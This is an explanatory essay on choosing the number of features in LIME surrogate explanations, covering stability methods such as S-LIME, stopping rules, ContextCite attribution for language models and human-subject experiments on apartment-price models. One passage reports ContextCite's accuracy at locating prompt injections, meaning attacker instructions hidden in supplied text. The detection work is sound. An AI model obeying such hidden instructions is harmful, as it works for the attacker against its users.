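Here c(m) is the prediction error of model m, 𝓛(m) is its complexity and ℓ is the highest complexity allowed. The "price of interpretability" is the trade-off between error and complexity as ℓ changes. If we use LIME's weighted loss as c and the number of features as 𝓛, the problem becomes LIME's objective with K = ℓ, and the trade-off is the curve of lowest achievable error against K.

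Their framework can also take the intermediate steps into account, by defining complexity as

𝓛_γ = Σ γᵏ · c(m_k)

where m_k is the model after k steps. For very large γ, the number of steps dominates, which brings back the ordinary feature count. For γ close to zero, the early steps matter most, so the measure favours models whose first coefficient is already useful on its own.

In the example of the children's ages, the best one-feature explanation gives height a coefficient of about 1.27 and has an error of 0.42. If that coefficient then has to stay fixed, adding weight only lowers the error to 0.39. Starting with a height coefficient of 2.12 gives a larger error at first (1.13), but adding weight then lowers it to 0.25. LIME avoids this tradeoff by refitting all the coefficients for each set of features. The drawback is that someone who moves from a one-feature explanation to a two-feature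 one may have to revise the coefficient they have already read.

Bertsimas and colleagues apply the framework to average test scores in California schools, with ten possible features. A model that used only the percentage of pupils with subsidised lunches had a mean squared error of 0.122. Adding average income and the percentage of English learners lowered it to 0.099, and adding spending per pupil lowered it to 0.097. The lowest achievable error was 0.095.

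The test scores were scaled to a variance of 1, so these errors correspond to R² values of about 0.88, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91. Dropping nine of the ten features therefore lowered R² by less than 0.03. But the coefficient for subsidised lunches was −0.87 in the one-feature model and −0.59 in the four-feature model. The one-feature model predicted almost as well but made this feature look nearly 50% more influential. This was an ordinary regression on school data, so it is not direct evidence about LIME, but the same arithmetic applies to a surrogate with correlated features.

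Evaluations of LIME itself usually fix the number of features, K, for each model and vary something else, such as the kernel width or the model's complexity. A reader can tell from these evaluations that a surrogate is inaccurate, but not how much of the inaccuracy comes from limiting it to K features. A researcher could measure this by refitting the surrogate on the same samples with several values of K and with all features, which requires no new queries to the model.

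Some studies report "fidelity" at several feature counts without measuring how much accuracy a shorter explanation loses. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) gives scores for 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82 features, but these are the numbers of top-ranked features removed from the input, and the surrogate's length doesn't change. For LIME explanations of a neural network, the score fell from 0.984 with three features removed to 0.734 with 82 removed. A surrogate's best R² on a fixed set of samples can't fall as K rises, so these scores measure something different from R².

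Koriche and colleagues did vary the limit, but their main measure was relevance error. This is the average squared difference between the model's output for the original input and its outputs for nearby inputs that match it on the features in the explanation. Suppose an explanation of a loan decision mentions only income and debt ratio. If 2% of otherwise random applicants who match the original applicant on both features get a different decision, the relevance error is 0.02.

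Relevance error directly measures how much the omitted features can still change the result. Koriche and colleagues' methods had lower relevance error than LIME across the feature limits they tested. They also proved that relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ times the surrogate's ordinary squared error, where k is the feature limit and a higher σ keeps the samples closer to the original. At σ = 2, this factor is about 1.9 for five features and 3.6 for ten, so a longer explanation needs a noticeably lower squared error to get the same guarantee.

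### The 2016 recall test

Ribeiro and colleagues tested in 2016 whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each classifier to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered for each prediction. With K = 10 and 15,000 samples per explanation, LIME recovered more than 90% of these words on average for both types of classifier and both datasets.

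The result was good evidence that LIME could find the relevant words in simple models. It provides no evidence about how much local accuracy is lost by limiting the number of words, because a list of ten always had room for every important word. The test also ignored the weights and didn't penalise irrelevant words. If a classifier used only four words for a review, a list with those four and six irrelevant ones would still have a recall of 100%.

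Gaudel and colleagues got less favourable results in a similar test on tabular data. For logistic regression, LIME's average recall was 0.88 on a diabetes dataset but only 0.52 on Compas, a dataset about criminal defendants. Precision, the share of listed features that the model used, matched recall on both datasets. The two measures are equal when the explanation lists as many features as there are important ones, so the missed features were probably again due to LIME choosing wrong ones, not to the limit on how many it could list.

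### Explaining a language model's answer

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of surrogate to find out which parts of a prompt led a language model to its answer. The researchers treat each sentence of the supplied text as an on-off feature. They delete random sets of sentences and record how likely the model is to produce its original answer each time. Then they fit a linear surrogate with the Lasso.

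The surrogate predicts the log-odds of the answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the effects of several sentences often can't be added on that scale. Log-odds have no such bounds, so using them can reduce nonlinearity error.

In one ContextCite example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences are responsible for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both is about the sum of their separate effects. ContextCite keeps each sentence with probability one half and uses no proximity kernel, so the squared-weight calculation applies if there are enough samples. A two-sentence explanation would lose very little local accuracy here.

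This pattern seems to be common. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 1,000 examples each from a news-summary dataset and a question-answering dataset and removed the sentences one at a time. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a generated statement by at least a factor of two. Often only a few sentences were relevant, even in long texts.

The Antarctica example used only 32 altered prompts for 98 sentences, because each prompt requires another run of the language model. With more weights than samples, ordinary least squares can usually fit every sample perfectly, with an R² of 1, but could still predict new samples badly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore tested their surrogates on altered prompts left out of the fit. With few samples, the Lasso surrogate was more accurate than ordinary least squares.

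When the surrogate is fitted to few samples, dropping features can make it more accurate. Each additional weight lets the surrogate fit more of the random variation in the samples, which can add more error than including the feature removes. The problem is much smaller for LIME's text explanations, which use 5,000 samples. Including fifty irrelevant words would raise the R² on those samples by only about 0.01.

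A small sample also distorts the remaining weights. Two independent on-off columns typically have a chance correlation of about 0.18, positive or negative, in 32 samples, compared with 0.014 in 5,000. One sentence's weight can therefore include part of another sentence's effect, even though the method deletes sentences independently.

ContextCite has a Lasso penalty of 0.01 instead of a fixed K, and users can choose how many of the top sentences to look at. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the supplied text. They checked how often the hidden instruction had the highest score and how often it was among the top three:

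| Model and attack | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, handwritten instructions | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, computer-optimised text | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, computer-optimised text | 98.8% | 100% |

Showing three sentences instead of one recovered all the missed cases in two of the three tests. The tests on Phi-3-mini used only about 20 examples each. They also favoured short explanations, because a single planted sentence caused most of the change in the model's behaviour.

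Later studies have applied the method to smaller units of text and longer conversations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same surrogate and penalty to score individual tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. It makes the same assumption that only a few sources matter for a given output.

That assumption may be less safe when an answer depends on a chain of earlier messages. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces such chains in conversations with AI agents. In one of its datasets, the median conversation had 77 sentences, but the researchers used only 64 altered versions, so the Lasso returned few non-zero weights. They suggest that this sparsity probably explains why ContextCite was worse at reaching distant sources than a method based on similarity of meaning, although ContextCite was better at identifying the links between messages.

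*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) instead estimates the effect of removing each source on its own. It studies how many model runs are enough to approximate these effects for all sources at once, if the model's behaviour meets a stability condition. But these effects can miss sources that repeat each other. If two sentences contain the same fact and either is enough for the answer, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero. A surrogate fitted to random deletions would give both a positive weight, because some samples lack both sentences.

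## Can the data show where to cut the list?

LIME samples perturbations at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Features with large effects usually appear in every run, but features near the cut often have similar weights, so a little sampling noise can change which ones the reader sees.

Suppose one word raises a probability by 5 percentage points and another by 4.5, and the list has room for only one. Each word is present in half the samples, and the surrogate's typical error is 12.5 points, as in the earlier five-feature example. With 1,000 samples, the weaker word would get the larger weight in about a third of runs. That share falls to about 16% with 5,000 samples, the Python package's default, and to almost zero with 100,000.

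### How much the list changes between runs

Zhou and colleagues measured this instability with a random forest that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. They explained one prediction 100 times, using the Lasso, 1,000 samples and K = 5. Only three features appeared in all 100 explanations.

They also ran LIME 20 times on one case and compared the feature lists from every pair of runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The index ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. They did the same for two hospital patients, using a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements an hour over 24 hours, or 600 inputs.

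| Features compared | Breast tumour | Sepsis, patient 1 | Sepsis, patient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Top 2 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Top 3 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

A shorter list can be less stable. For the tumour, the same two features always ranked in the top two, but their order varied. A one-feature explanation would therefore have changed more often than one with two or three features.

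Two five-feature lists score 0.67 if they share four features, 0.43 if they share three and 0.25 if they share two. The lists for the sepsis patients therefore typically shared about two features or fewer.

The tumour in the table was a less stable case than most. The top five had an average index of 0.80 across 50 breast-cancer cases and 0.34 across 50 sepsis patients. Zhou and colleagues used a fifth of the package's default number of samples, so people who keep the default should see smaller changes.

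Some explanations hardly vary between runs. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on a message that a classifier had to assign to an electronics or a cryptography newsgroup. With K = 3, LIME chose the same words every time.

### S-LIME draws samples until the order is settled

Zhou and colleagues propose a remedy called S-LIME, for "stabilized LIME". The Lasso path lets features in one by one, according to how strongly they are correlated with the residual. S-LIME adds a test before each new feature:

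1. Draw an initial set of samples, for example 1,000, and start the Lasso path.
2. Find the two remaining candidates that are most strongly correlated with the residual, and measure the gap between their correlations.
3. Estimate the chance that a fresh set of samples would reverse their order.
4. If this chance is low enough, for example below 5%, let the leading candidate in and move on to the next place. Otherwise, work out how many samples would settle the order, draw them and start the path again.
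5. Stop when K features have entered.

The leading candidate passes the test if

Δ > z · √(2σ²/n)

Here Δ is the gap, n is the number of samples, and z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. Each sample adds a little to both candidates' correlations, and σ² is the variance of the difference between the two amounts. The 2 appears because the current samples and the imagined fresh set are both random. Rearranging gives the number of samples needed:

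n > 2z²σ² / Δ²

Halving the gap between two features quadruples the number of samples needed to separate them. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the complex model is x₁ + 0.75·x₂ + 0.7·x₃, with three independent features and no noise. x₂ should enter second, but with 1,000 samples x₃ entered second instead in about 20% of runs. According to the formula, separating the two reliably takes about 7,000 samples. If the last weight were 0.745 instead of 0.7, it would take more than 700,000.

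S-LIME made the explanations much more repeatable. With at most 10,000 samples, the Jaccard index for the tumour rose to 1.0 for the top four features and 0.85 for the top five. With at most 100,000 samples, the index for the two sepsis patients was at least 0.78 at every list length.

The remaining variation for the tumour came from two measurements, mean radius and worst concave points, which had almost the same effect, so either could rank fifth. If two features have exactly the same effect, no number of samples can separate them, so S-LIME has to cap the number of samples. Once it reaches the cap, it runs the path once more without the tests and returns the result.

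Readers can't tell a list that has failed its tests from one that has passed. When two features nearly tie, it might be more helpful to show both or to tell the reader that they are nearly interchangeable. S-LIME can't do this because it always returns K features, a number the user sets in advance. *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, a 2020 paper on measuring the same kind of instability, also leaves the number of features to the practitioner.

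More samples make an explanation more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. *Approximation Trees* (2018), a forerunner of S-LIME, used a decision tree as the surrogate for a random forest. Raising the maximum number of samples from 10,000 to 1,000,000 made the tree's structure much more stable but hardly improved its match to the forest.

### What a ranking guarantee covers

S-LIME tests the leading candidate only against the runner-up, and doesn't correct for the greater chance of a mistake when it runs five tests. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) offers stricter guarantees. One of its procedures guarantees, up to a set error rate, that the top K features are in the right order. Another guarantees only that the right K features are in the list, which is enough if the reader doesn't care about their order.

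For LIME, they used S-LIME with a stricter limit on each test's error rate. With K = 5, an overall error rate of 10% allows each test an error rate of 1%. They also added three lines of code that raise a flag when the software reaches its sample limit before every test has passed.

Experiments on five datasets used up to 100,000 samples per explanation. With K = 2, the order was wrong in at most 8% of runs, even for the worst input. With K = 5, there were no errors on three datasets, but on the other two the procedure could not reliably pass all its tests within the sample limit. The error rates cover only inputs for which it passed every test in at least 90% of runs. The guarantee therefore seems to hold when the procedure passes its tests, but even 100,000 samples may not be enough to rank five features.

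Goldwasser and Hooker also have a procedure that returns a value of K. It tests whether the top feature really ranks first, then whether the next one ranks second, and stops at the first failure. They applied it to Shapley values for a credit dataset with 20 features. The median number of verified features was one, rising to two when they allowed a 20% error rate. At a 5% error rate, the procedure couldn't verify the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

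Setting K this way would show one or two features for most inputs. The omitted features might still have large effects, because a feature can fail the test if its effect is almost the same as another's.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a similar rule. They run the explanation method 50 times, estimate how each feature's score varies, and find the longest list of top features whose scores barely overlap, meaning that their separation is at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two normally distributed scores with the same spread meet this threshold if their averages differ by at least about 2.7 standard deviations.

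If the order within the list doesn't matter, the test is only whether the top features as a group are clearly separate from the rest. On a dataset about customers leaving a company, about 30% of LIME's four-feature explanations passed, compared with about 60% of its six-feature ones. A cut after four features probably fell between features with similar scores more often than a cut after six.

Conti and colleagues suggest using this check to decide how long an explanation should be. They also warn that stability doesn't imply accuracy, since a method that returned the same arbitrary scores every time would be perfectly stable. The suggested length also depends on the number of samples. With enough samples, scores become almost identical from run to run, so even tiny differences count as clear separation. This already happened with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, on two of their four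 datasets, where their rule would keep every feature.

### Why more samples lengthen the list

Statisticians often use significance tests because data are scarce. A medical trial has a limited number of patients, and a test helps researchers avoid mistaking a chance difference between them for a real one. LIME gets its data by querying a model, so the analyst decides how many samples to collect. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. At that speed, a million samples would take about ten minutes.

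With enough samples, a test can detect any effect that isn't exactly zero. If the rule is to show every statistically significant feature, the analyst can therefore make the list longer by drawing more samples, even though the model and its prediction stay the same.

Information criteria have the same problem. They add a charge for each feature to a measure of the surrogate's error, then pick the K with the lowest total. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

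BIC(K) = n · ln(E_K) + K · ln(n)

where E_K is the mean squared error with K features. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) charges 2 per feature instead of ln(n). The benefit of a lower error is proportional to n, while the charge for a feature grows very slowly or not at all, so every real effect is eventually worth its charge. In the earlier five-feature example, BIC would keep every feature from about 130 samples upwards, ignoring sampling noise.

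Cross-validation fits the surrogate to some of the samples and picks the K that best predicts the rest. This prevents the surrogate from fitting noise, but it still keeps features with tiny real effects once there are enough samples to estimate their weights precisely, because they also improve predictions on new samples. A common variant picks the shortest list whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. The standard error also shrinks as the number of samples grows, so this variant eventually keeps those features too.

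The table below shows the approximate smallest effect each rule would keep, in percentage points of probability. It assumes that features are uncorrelated and each present in half of the samples, that the surrogate's typical error is 12.5 points, and that samples are not weighted by proximity.

| Samples | Cross-validation | Significance at 5% | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
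| 5,000 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

With a million samples, all three rules would include a word that changes the probability by a tenth of a percentage point, which few readers would want to see. The significance test would also include about one in twenty of the features that have no effect, however many samples the analyst drew.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) ran into this problem in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, when they extended the idea behind S-LIME to other surrogates, such as decision trees and rule lists. Larger samples produced more complex surrogates, which were harder to read and stabilise, so the team set a maximum size in advance.

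These rules are more useful when each sample takes a lot of compute, as in ContextCite. Cross-validation can then show that the samples don't support a longer list. But this gives only an upper limit on K, and the limit rises with the number of samples.

A non-zero weight also doesn't mean that the feature affects the model right at the input. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider a model that switches between two formulas:

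- if x₆ ≤ 0, the output is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂;
- if x₆ > 0, the output is a₃x₃ + a₄x₄.

For an input with a negative x₆, small changes to x₃ and x₄ have no effect. But some of LIME's samples will have a positive x₆, and in those samples x₃ and x₄ affect the output. If the features are independent and 30% of the weighted samples have a positive x₆, the surrogate gives x₃ a weight of 0.3·a₃. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of this weight more precise but doesn't move it toward zero.

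Amoukou and Brunel argue that a sound local explanation should give x₃ and x₄ no importance. This seems right if the reader wants to know what the model did with this input, but LIME's weights fairly describe the average behaviour across its neighbourhood. Either way, the size of the neighbourhood matters here, not the number of samples. In a similar experiment by Zhang and colleagues, LIME tended to pick the features that determined which formula applied instead of those in the formula. For one input, LIME picked up the features that mattered locally when it sampled ten times closer.

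### Rules based on the size of the effect

Other rules keep a feature only if its contribution reaches a minimum size. Under these rules, the list usually settles at a fixed length as the number of samples grows.

One option is to use the smallest K that reaches a minimum weighted R², such as 0.8. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) recommends always checking a measure of fit such as R² before trusting a LIME explanation, and notes that a poor fit is itself informative because it often indicates strong nonlinearity or interactions between features. However, a minimum R² is more useful for deciding whether to show an explanation than for deciding how long it should be. If nonlinearity keeps even the full surrogate below the minimum, adding features makes the explanation longer but still leaves its fit too poor.

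It makes more sense to choose K by requiring the short surrogate to keep a set share of the full surrogate's fit. If that share is 95%, the five-feature example needs three features, and the earlier example with 20 equal weights needs 19. The rule works well in the first case. In the second, the list may be too long to read, but its length does show that no short list would describe the model well.

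Another option is to cut where the weights drop sharply. With weights of 30, 28, 26, 3 and 2 points, most people would stop after the third feature. This cut also makes the list more stable, since sampling noise is unlikely to move a feature across such a large gap.

Many lists have no obvious gap, though. In the five-feature example, the weights are 30, 20, 10, 5 and 5 points. The largest drop is 10 points, after both the first and the second feature. If we compare ratios instead, the largest drop is by half, after both the second and the third feature. The rule could therefore justify showing one, two or three features, depending on how we measure the gap and break ties.

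Plotting fidelity against K can at least rule out some lengths. *LEMON* (2021) adapts LIME to explain how a model decides whether two database records describe the same thing. In a test on one dataset, the explanations' faithfulness changed little once K reached 3, while very low values lost too much detail. The curve gave no reason to prefer five features to three or eight, and the method uses K = 5 because its developers consider this a reasonable number for users in practice.

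### A different K for each input

Most of these rules could give a different K for each input, which makes sense in principle because some predictions depend on far more features than others.

In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) tested a rule for text that keeps a token if its score is higher than both its neighbours' scores and above the average for the text. Their model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentence pairs had 21 tokens on average, and human annotators had highlighted an average of about 4 (standard deviation 3) to explain the correct answer.

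Kamp and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME, and measured how often they picked the same tokens. For the two methods that agreed least with the others, a variable K improved agreement compared with a fixed K of 1 to 4. The benefit was almost gone at K = 5 and absent above that.

This is weak evidence against a variable K, because agreement tends to rise with list length. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) points out that too high a K includes unimportant tokens and artificially boosts agreement. Methods can also agree with each other without matching the model. Since the rule depends on token order, it doesn't carry over to tables, whose columns usually have no natural order.

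In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) choose the explanation's length separately for each input. They rank the words with a method such as LIME, then mask the top word, the top two, and so on up to a maximum. They keep the length that changes the model's output most. When they also let the ranking method and the requirement that words be adjacent vary between inputs, the model's predictions depended more on the words in these explanations than on those in explanations with fixed settings.

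Part of this advantage comes from the evaluation itself, because Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the explanations by masking words and measuring the change in output, which is almost the same method they had used to choose them. The rule also tends to produce long lists. If every word on the list supports the prediction and their effects add up, masking one more word always changes the output further, so the rule gives the longest list allowed. Chrysostomou and Aletras set this maximum themselves, at 10% or 20% of the text. For their reading-comprehension passages, which averaged 305 words, it came to about 61 words.

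A simpler rule would be to show every word whose effect is clearly above some minimum, such as 2 percentage points, which statistical tests are well suited to check. With 5,000 samples and the assumptions in the table above, a weight has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. A word with a weight of 3 points would qualify, but one with a weight of 2.3 points would need more samples. Drawing more samples would make the list more reliable without filling it with trivial effects. K would vary with the input.

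Kamp and colleagues note that scores tend to be smaller when a sentence has more tokens, so a fixed minimum score selects too few of them. With a minimum of 2 points, the list would be empty if fifty words each contributed 1 point, even though together they would account for 50 points. The software could report their combined effect in a single line, but someone would still have to choose the minimum, and drawing more samples can't show what it should be.

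## Do people predict a model better, and catch its errors, when it shows two features instead of eight?

Only experiments with people can show how many features a reader needs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the selling prices of apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. The team preregistered its hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data.

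The experiments measured how well people could predict the model's output (forward simulation), how well they noticed and corrected its wrong predictions (error detection), and how closely they followed it when its predictions were good.

### The same prices, described in four ways

The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York City, and the participants were laypeople from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, floor area, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

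The two-feature model used only bathrooms and floor area. According to the instructions that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave participants, it worked like this:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For one bathroom and 925 square feet, the formula gives $1,015,000. The screen rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000, so participants saw $1.0 million. The eight-feature model used the same formula plus a term for each of the other six features.

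Both models explained 82% of the variance in prices. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions agreed. The groups therefore saw the same facts and almost always the same predictions, and only the description of the model differed.

Half of the participants saw the model's coefficients and half did not. Even when the coefficients were hidden, arrows on the screen showed which features the model used. The model used either two or eight features, so there were four groups. In the first two experiments, a fifth group had no model.

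Experiment 1 had 1,250 participants. They practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the selling price themselves.

### Two visible features were the easiest to predict

The researchers measured simulation error as the absolute difference between a participant's guess and the model's prediction. People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients had much lower simulation error than the other three groups (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001).

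The largest difference between any two groups was $129,000, on apartments with an average price of $1.2 million. The published test statistics are enough to work out roughly where the other groups stood. This table shows each group's average simulation error compared with the best group:

| | Two features | Eight features |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients visible | Lowest error | $129,000 higher |
| Coefficients hidden | About $74,000 higher | About $107,000 higher |

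Fewer features helped a lot when people could see the coefficients, and only a little (about $33,000) when they couldn't. Seeing eight coefficients was slightly worse than seeing none.

That last result makes sense given the arithmetic. Most people can at least estimate the two-feature formula's output in their heads. The eight-feature formula includes distances in thousandths of a mile and a negative coefficient for total rooms, which corrects for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw no coefficients could still guess from the ten practice apartments.

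The researchers decided to test whether the visible eight-feature model was the hardest to predict only after seeing the data, which makes the evidence weaker. But it was the hardest to predict in both of the first two experiments (t(994) = 7.96 and t(594) = 7.23).

People may also have learned the two-feature formula. In a small pilot for experiment 3, participants estimated each price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature coefficients on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions. *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Jiang, Argote and Singh, 2025) distinguishes learning from an AI system, which improves people's own decisions, from learning about it, which helps them decide how much weight to give its advice. The pilot suggests that a short visible formula can help people learn from a model, although anyone who copies the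 formula also copies its mistakes.

### People did not follow the short model more closely

For ordinary apartments, participants with a model made smaller errors than those without one, but larger errors than the model itself. On average, they would have done better to follow the model's predictions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the model's predictions most closely when it had two features and visible coefficients. They found no significant difference in how closely people followed that model and the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients in experiment 1 (p = 0.5), experiment 2 (p = 0.63) or experiment 3 (p = 0.38). The number of features, considered separately from visibility, also had no significant effect in any experiment (p = 0.14, 0.26 and 0.42). The team designed experiment 1 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a small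 effect could have gone undetected.

Experiment 3 also used a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Weight of advice is 0 when a person ignores the model and 1 when they adopt its prediction. The average was 0.64 in both groups with visible coefficients and 0.55 for the hidden two-feature model. Visible coefficients raised the weight of advice overall (p = 0.001), but the number of features had no significant effect (p = 0.15).

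I would not read much into the effect of visibility, though, because

 in experiment 1 it went the other way: people who saw coefficients strayed slightly further from the model's predictions (p = 0.016).

People's reported confidence in the model also didn't match their behaviour. In experiment 1, people with the visible two-feature model reported more confidence in its predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Experiment 2 found no significant difference. A survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), summarises the study as showing that people trusted the predictions of the short transparent model. That overstates the result, because the difference in reported confidence was small, didn't replicate, and wasn't accompanied by a difference in behaviour.

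Participants' own price estimates were least accurate with the visible eight-feature model, but this was another unplanned comparison and the differences were small. In experiment 1, the best and worst of the four groups differed by about $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average price.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

To test whether people would catch the models' errors, the researchers ended experiment 1 with two apartments that the models overpriced because they added $350,000 for every bathroom.

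One apartment was a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms that sold for $649,000. The two-feature model valued it at about $1.2 million and the eight-feature model at about $1.1 million. People who had a model made worse estimates than people who had none, and those who saw the model's coefficients did worse than those who didn't (p < 0.001). Yet people who saw coefficients did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction. These results are hard to reconcile, since moving away from such a high prediction usually means moving toward the actual price.

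The other apartment allows a cleaner comparison because both models priced it at $1.5 million. The researchers invented it, giving it one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula would have priced it at only $816,000 with one bathroom. There is no actual selling price to check against, but it's hard to believe that two extra bathrooms would add about $700,000 to the price of such a small apartment.

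People who saw the model's coefficients corrected its price less than people who didn't (p = 0.003). The group with the visible two-feature model gave an average estimate of $1.48 million, almost the same as the model's. Before the experiment, the team had expected visible coefficients to help people catch the model's mistake, since anyone could see how much each bathroom added.

The effect was modest. The published statistics imply that visible coefficients reduced the average correction by about $37,000, or 2.5% of the model's price.

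Experiment 2 repeated the test with 750 new participants to check whether people had done badly only because New York prices were unfamiliar. It divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to typical US prices. The main results were the same, and the difference on the three-bathroom apartment was larger, at about 4.5% of the model's price.

Coefficients may not help partly because they show how the model reached a price but not whether it is right. To judge whether $350,000 per bathroom makes sense here, a person has to do much of the valuation themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a similar problem in earlier experiments on hard tasks, where the explanations were often as difficult to understand as the task itself.

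### Guessing first

In experiment 3, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they learned anything about the model. They then went through the apartments again, saw the model's predictions and gave final estimates. Unlike earlier participants, they did not have to guess what the model would predict.

This time, showing people the coefficients made no detectable difference to how much they corrected the three-bathroom apartment's price (p = 0.85). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why the earlier effect disappeared.

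One possible explanation is information overload, by which the researchers mean a crowded display rather than too much to hold in memory. The coefficients may have drawn attention away from the apartment's details, so people failed to notice the unusual number of bathrooms. In experiment 3, people had already studied each apartment without a model on the screen.

The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who saw the two-feature coefficients could work out that the model would predict a very high price, so the number on their screen was high. People who couldn't see the coefficients tended to guess lower, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the strange layout. In experiment 3, the screen showed each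 person's own first estimate instead.

Experiment 3 changed both things at once, so it can't separate the two explanations.

### Adding a warning

Experiment 4 had 800 participants and used only the two-feature model. It dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, so that guess could no longer anchor them. When an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, half of the participants saw a red message asking them to take this into account. The test included the same three-bathroom apartment and an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

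Without the message, people who saw coefficients again corrected both prices less than people who didn't (p < 0.001 for each). With the message, both groups made larger corrections, and the difference between them was no longer significant (p = 0.996 and p = 0.10).

The effect appeared even when participants didn't guess the model's prediction, so anchoring on such a guess can't be the whole explanation. Anchoring may have contributed in the first two experiments, but none of the four tested it separately.

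The results fit the overload explanation better, but they don't establish it. In the first two experiments, the group whose average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment was closest to the model's had seen only two coefficients and a constant. If the amount of detail were the main problem, people who saw eight coefficients should have been the worst at correcting the model's price. Anchoring could explain why the two-coefficient group stayed closest, because that group was also the best at predicting the model's price.

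Alternatively, people may have noticed the bathrooms but accepted the high price because the formula gave them a reason for it. The warning would both weaken that reason and draw attention to the layout, so experiment 4 can't show whether people missed the problem or were persuaded that there wasn't one. Some people may also have just done what the message asked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they collected no data on how participants reasoned, and recommend interviews and think-aloud studies.

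### Did two features help people catch the error?

The researchers left the eight-feature model out of experiment 4 because the number of features had not seemed to strongly affect error detection. Their statistical tables are less clear on this point. The table below shows how much each factor changed the average distance between people's estimates and the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment, as a percentage of that price. The percentages are approximate and derived from the published statistics.

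| Experiment | Visible or hidden coefficients | Two or eight features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% (p = 0.003) | 0.9% (p = 0.29) |
| 2 | 4.5% (p < 0.001) | 2.2% (p = 0.045) |
| 3 | 0.2% (p = 0.85) | 2.9% (p = 0.001) |

In experiment 3, the number of features made a slightly larger difference than visible coefficients did in experiment 1. The test doesn't show which model led to larger corrections. In experiment 2, the group averages suggest that people with the two-feature model corrected the price less.

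These comparisons weren't among the preregistered hypotheses, and they all depend on a single invented apartment, so they don't establish that short models make people worse at catching errors. They also don't show that the number of features is irrelevant, and they don't support the idea that a shorter model makes errors easier to catch.

### Related experiments

Experiment 2 is a close replication, but the same team ran it. Other researchers have studied related questions with different designs.

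Explanations can make people worse at reasoning about a model's errors. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), 150 crowd workers tried to guess which wrong label a model had chosen. Across 3,800 submissions, visual explanations lowered their accuracy by roughly 10%. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) raises a similar concern, based on a field study at a large multinational fashion company. Neither study isolates the effect of the number of features.

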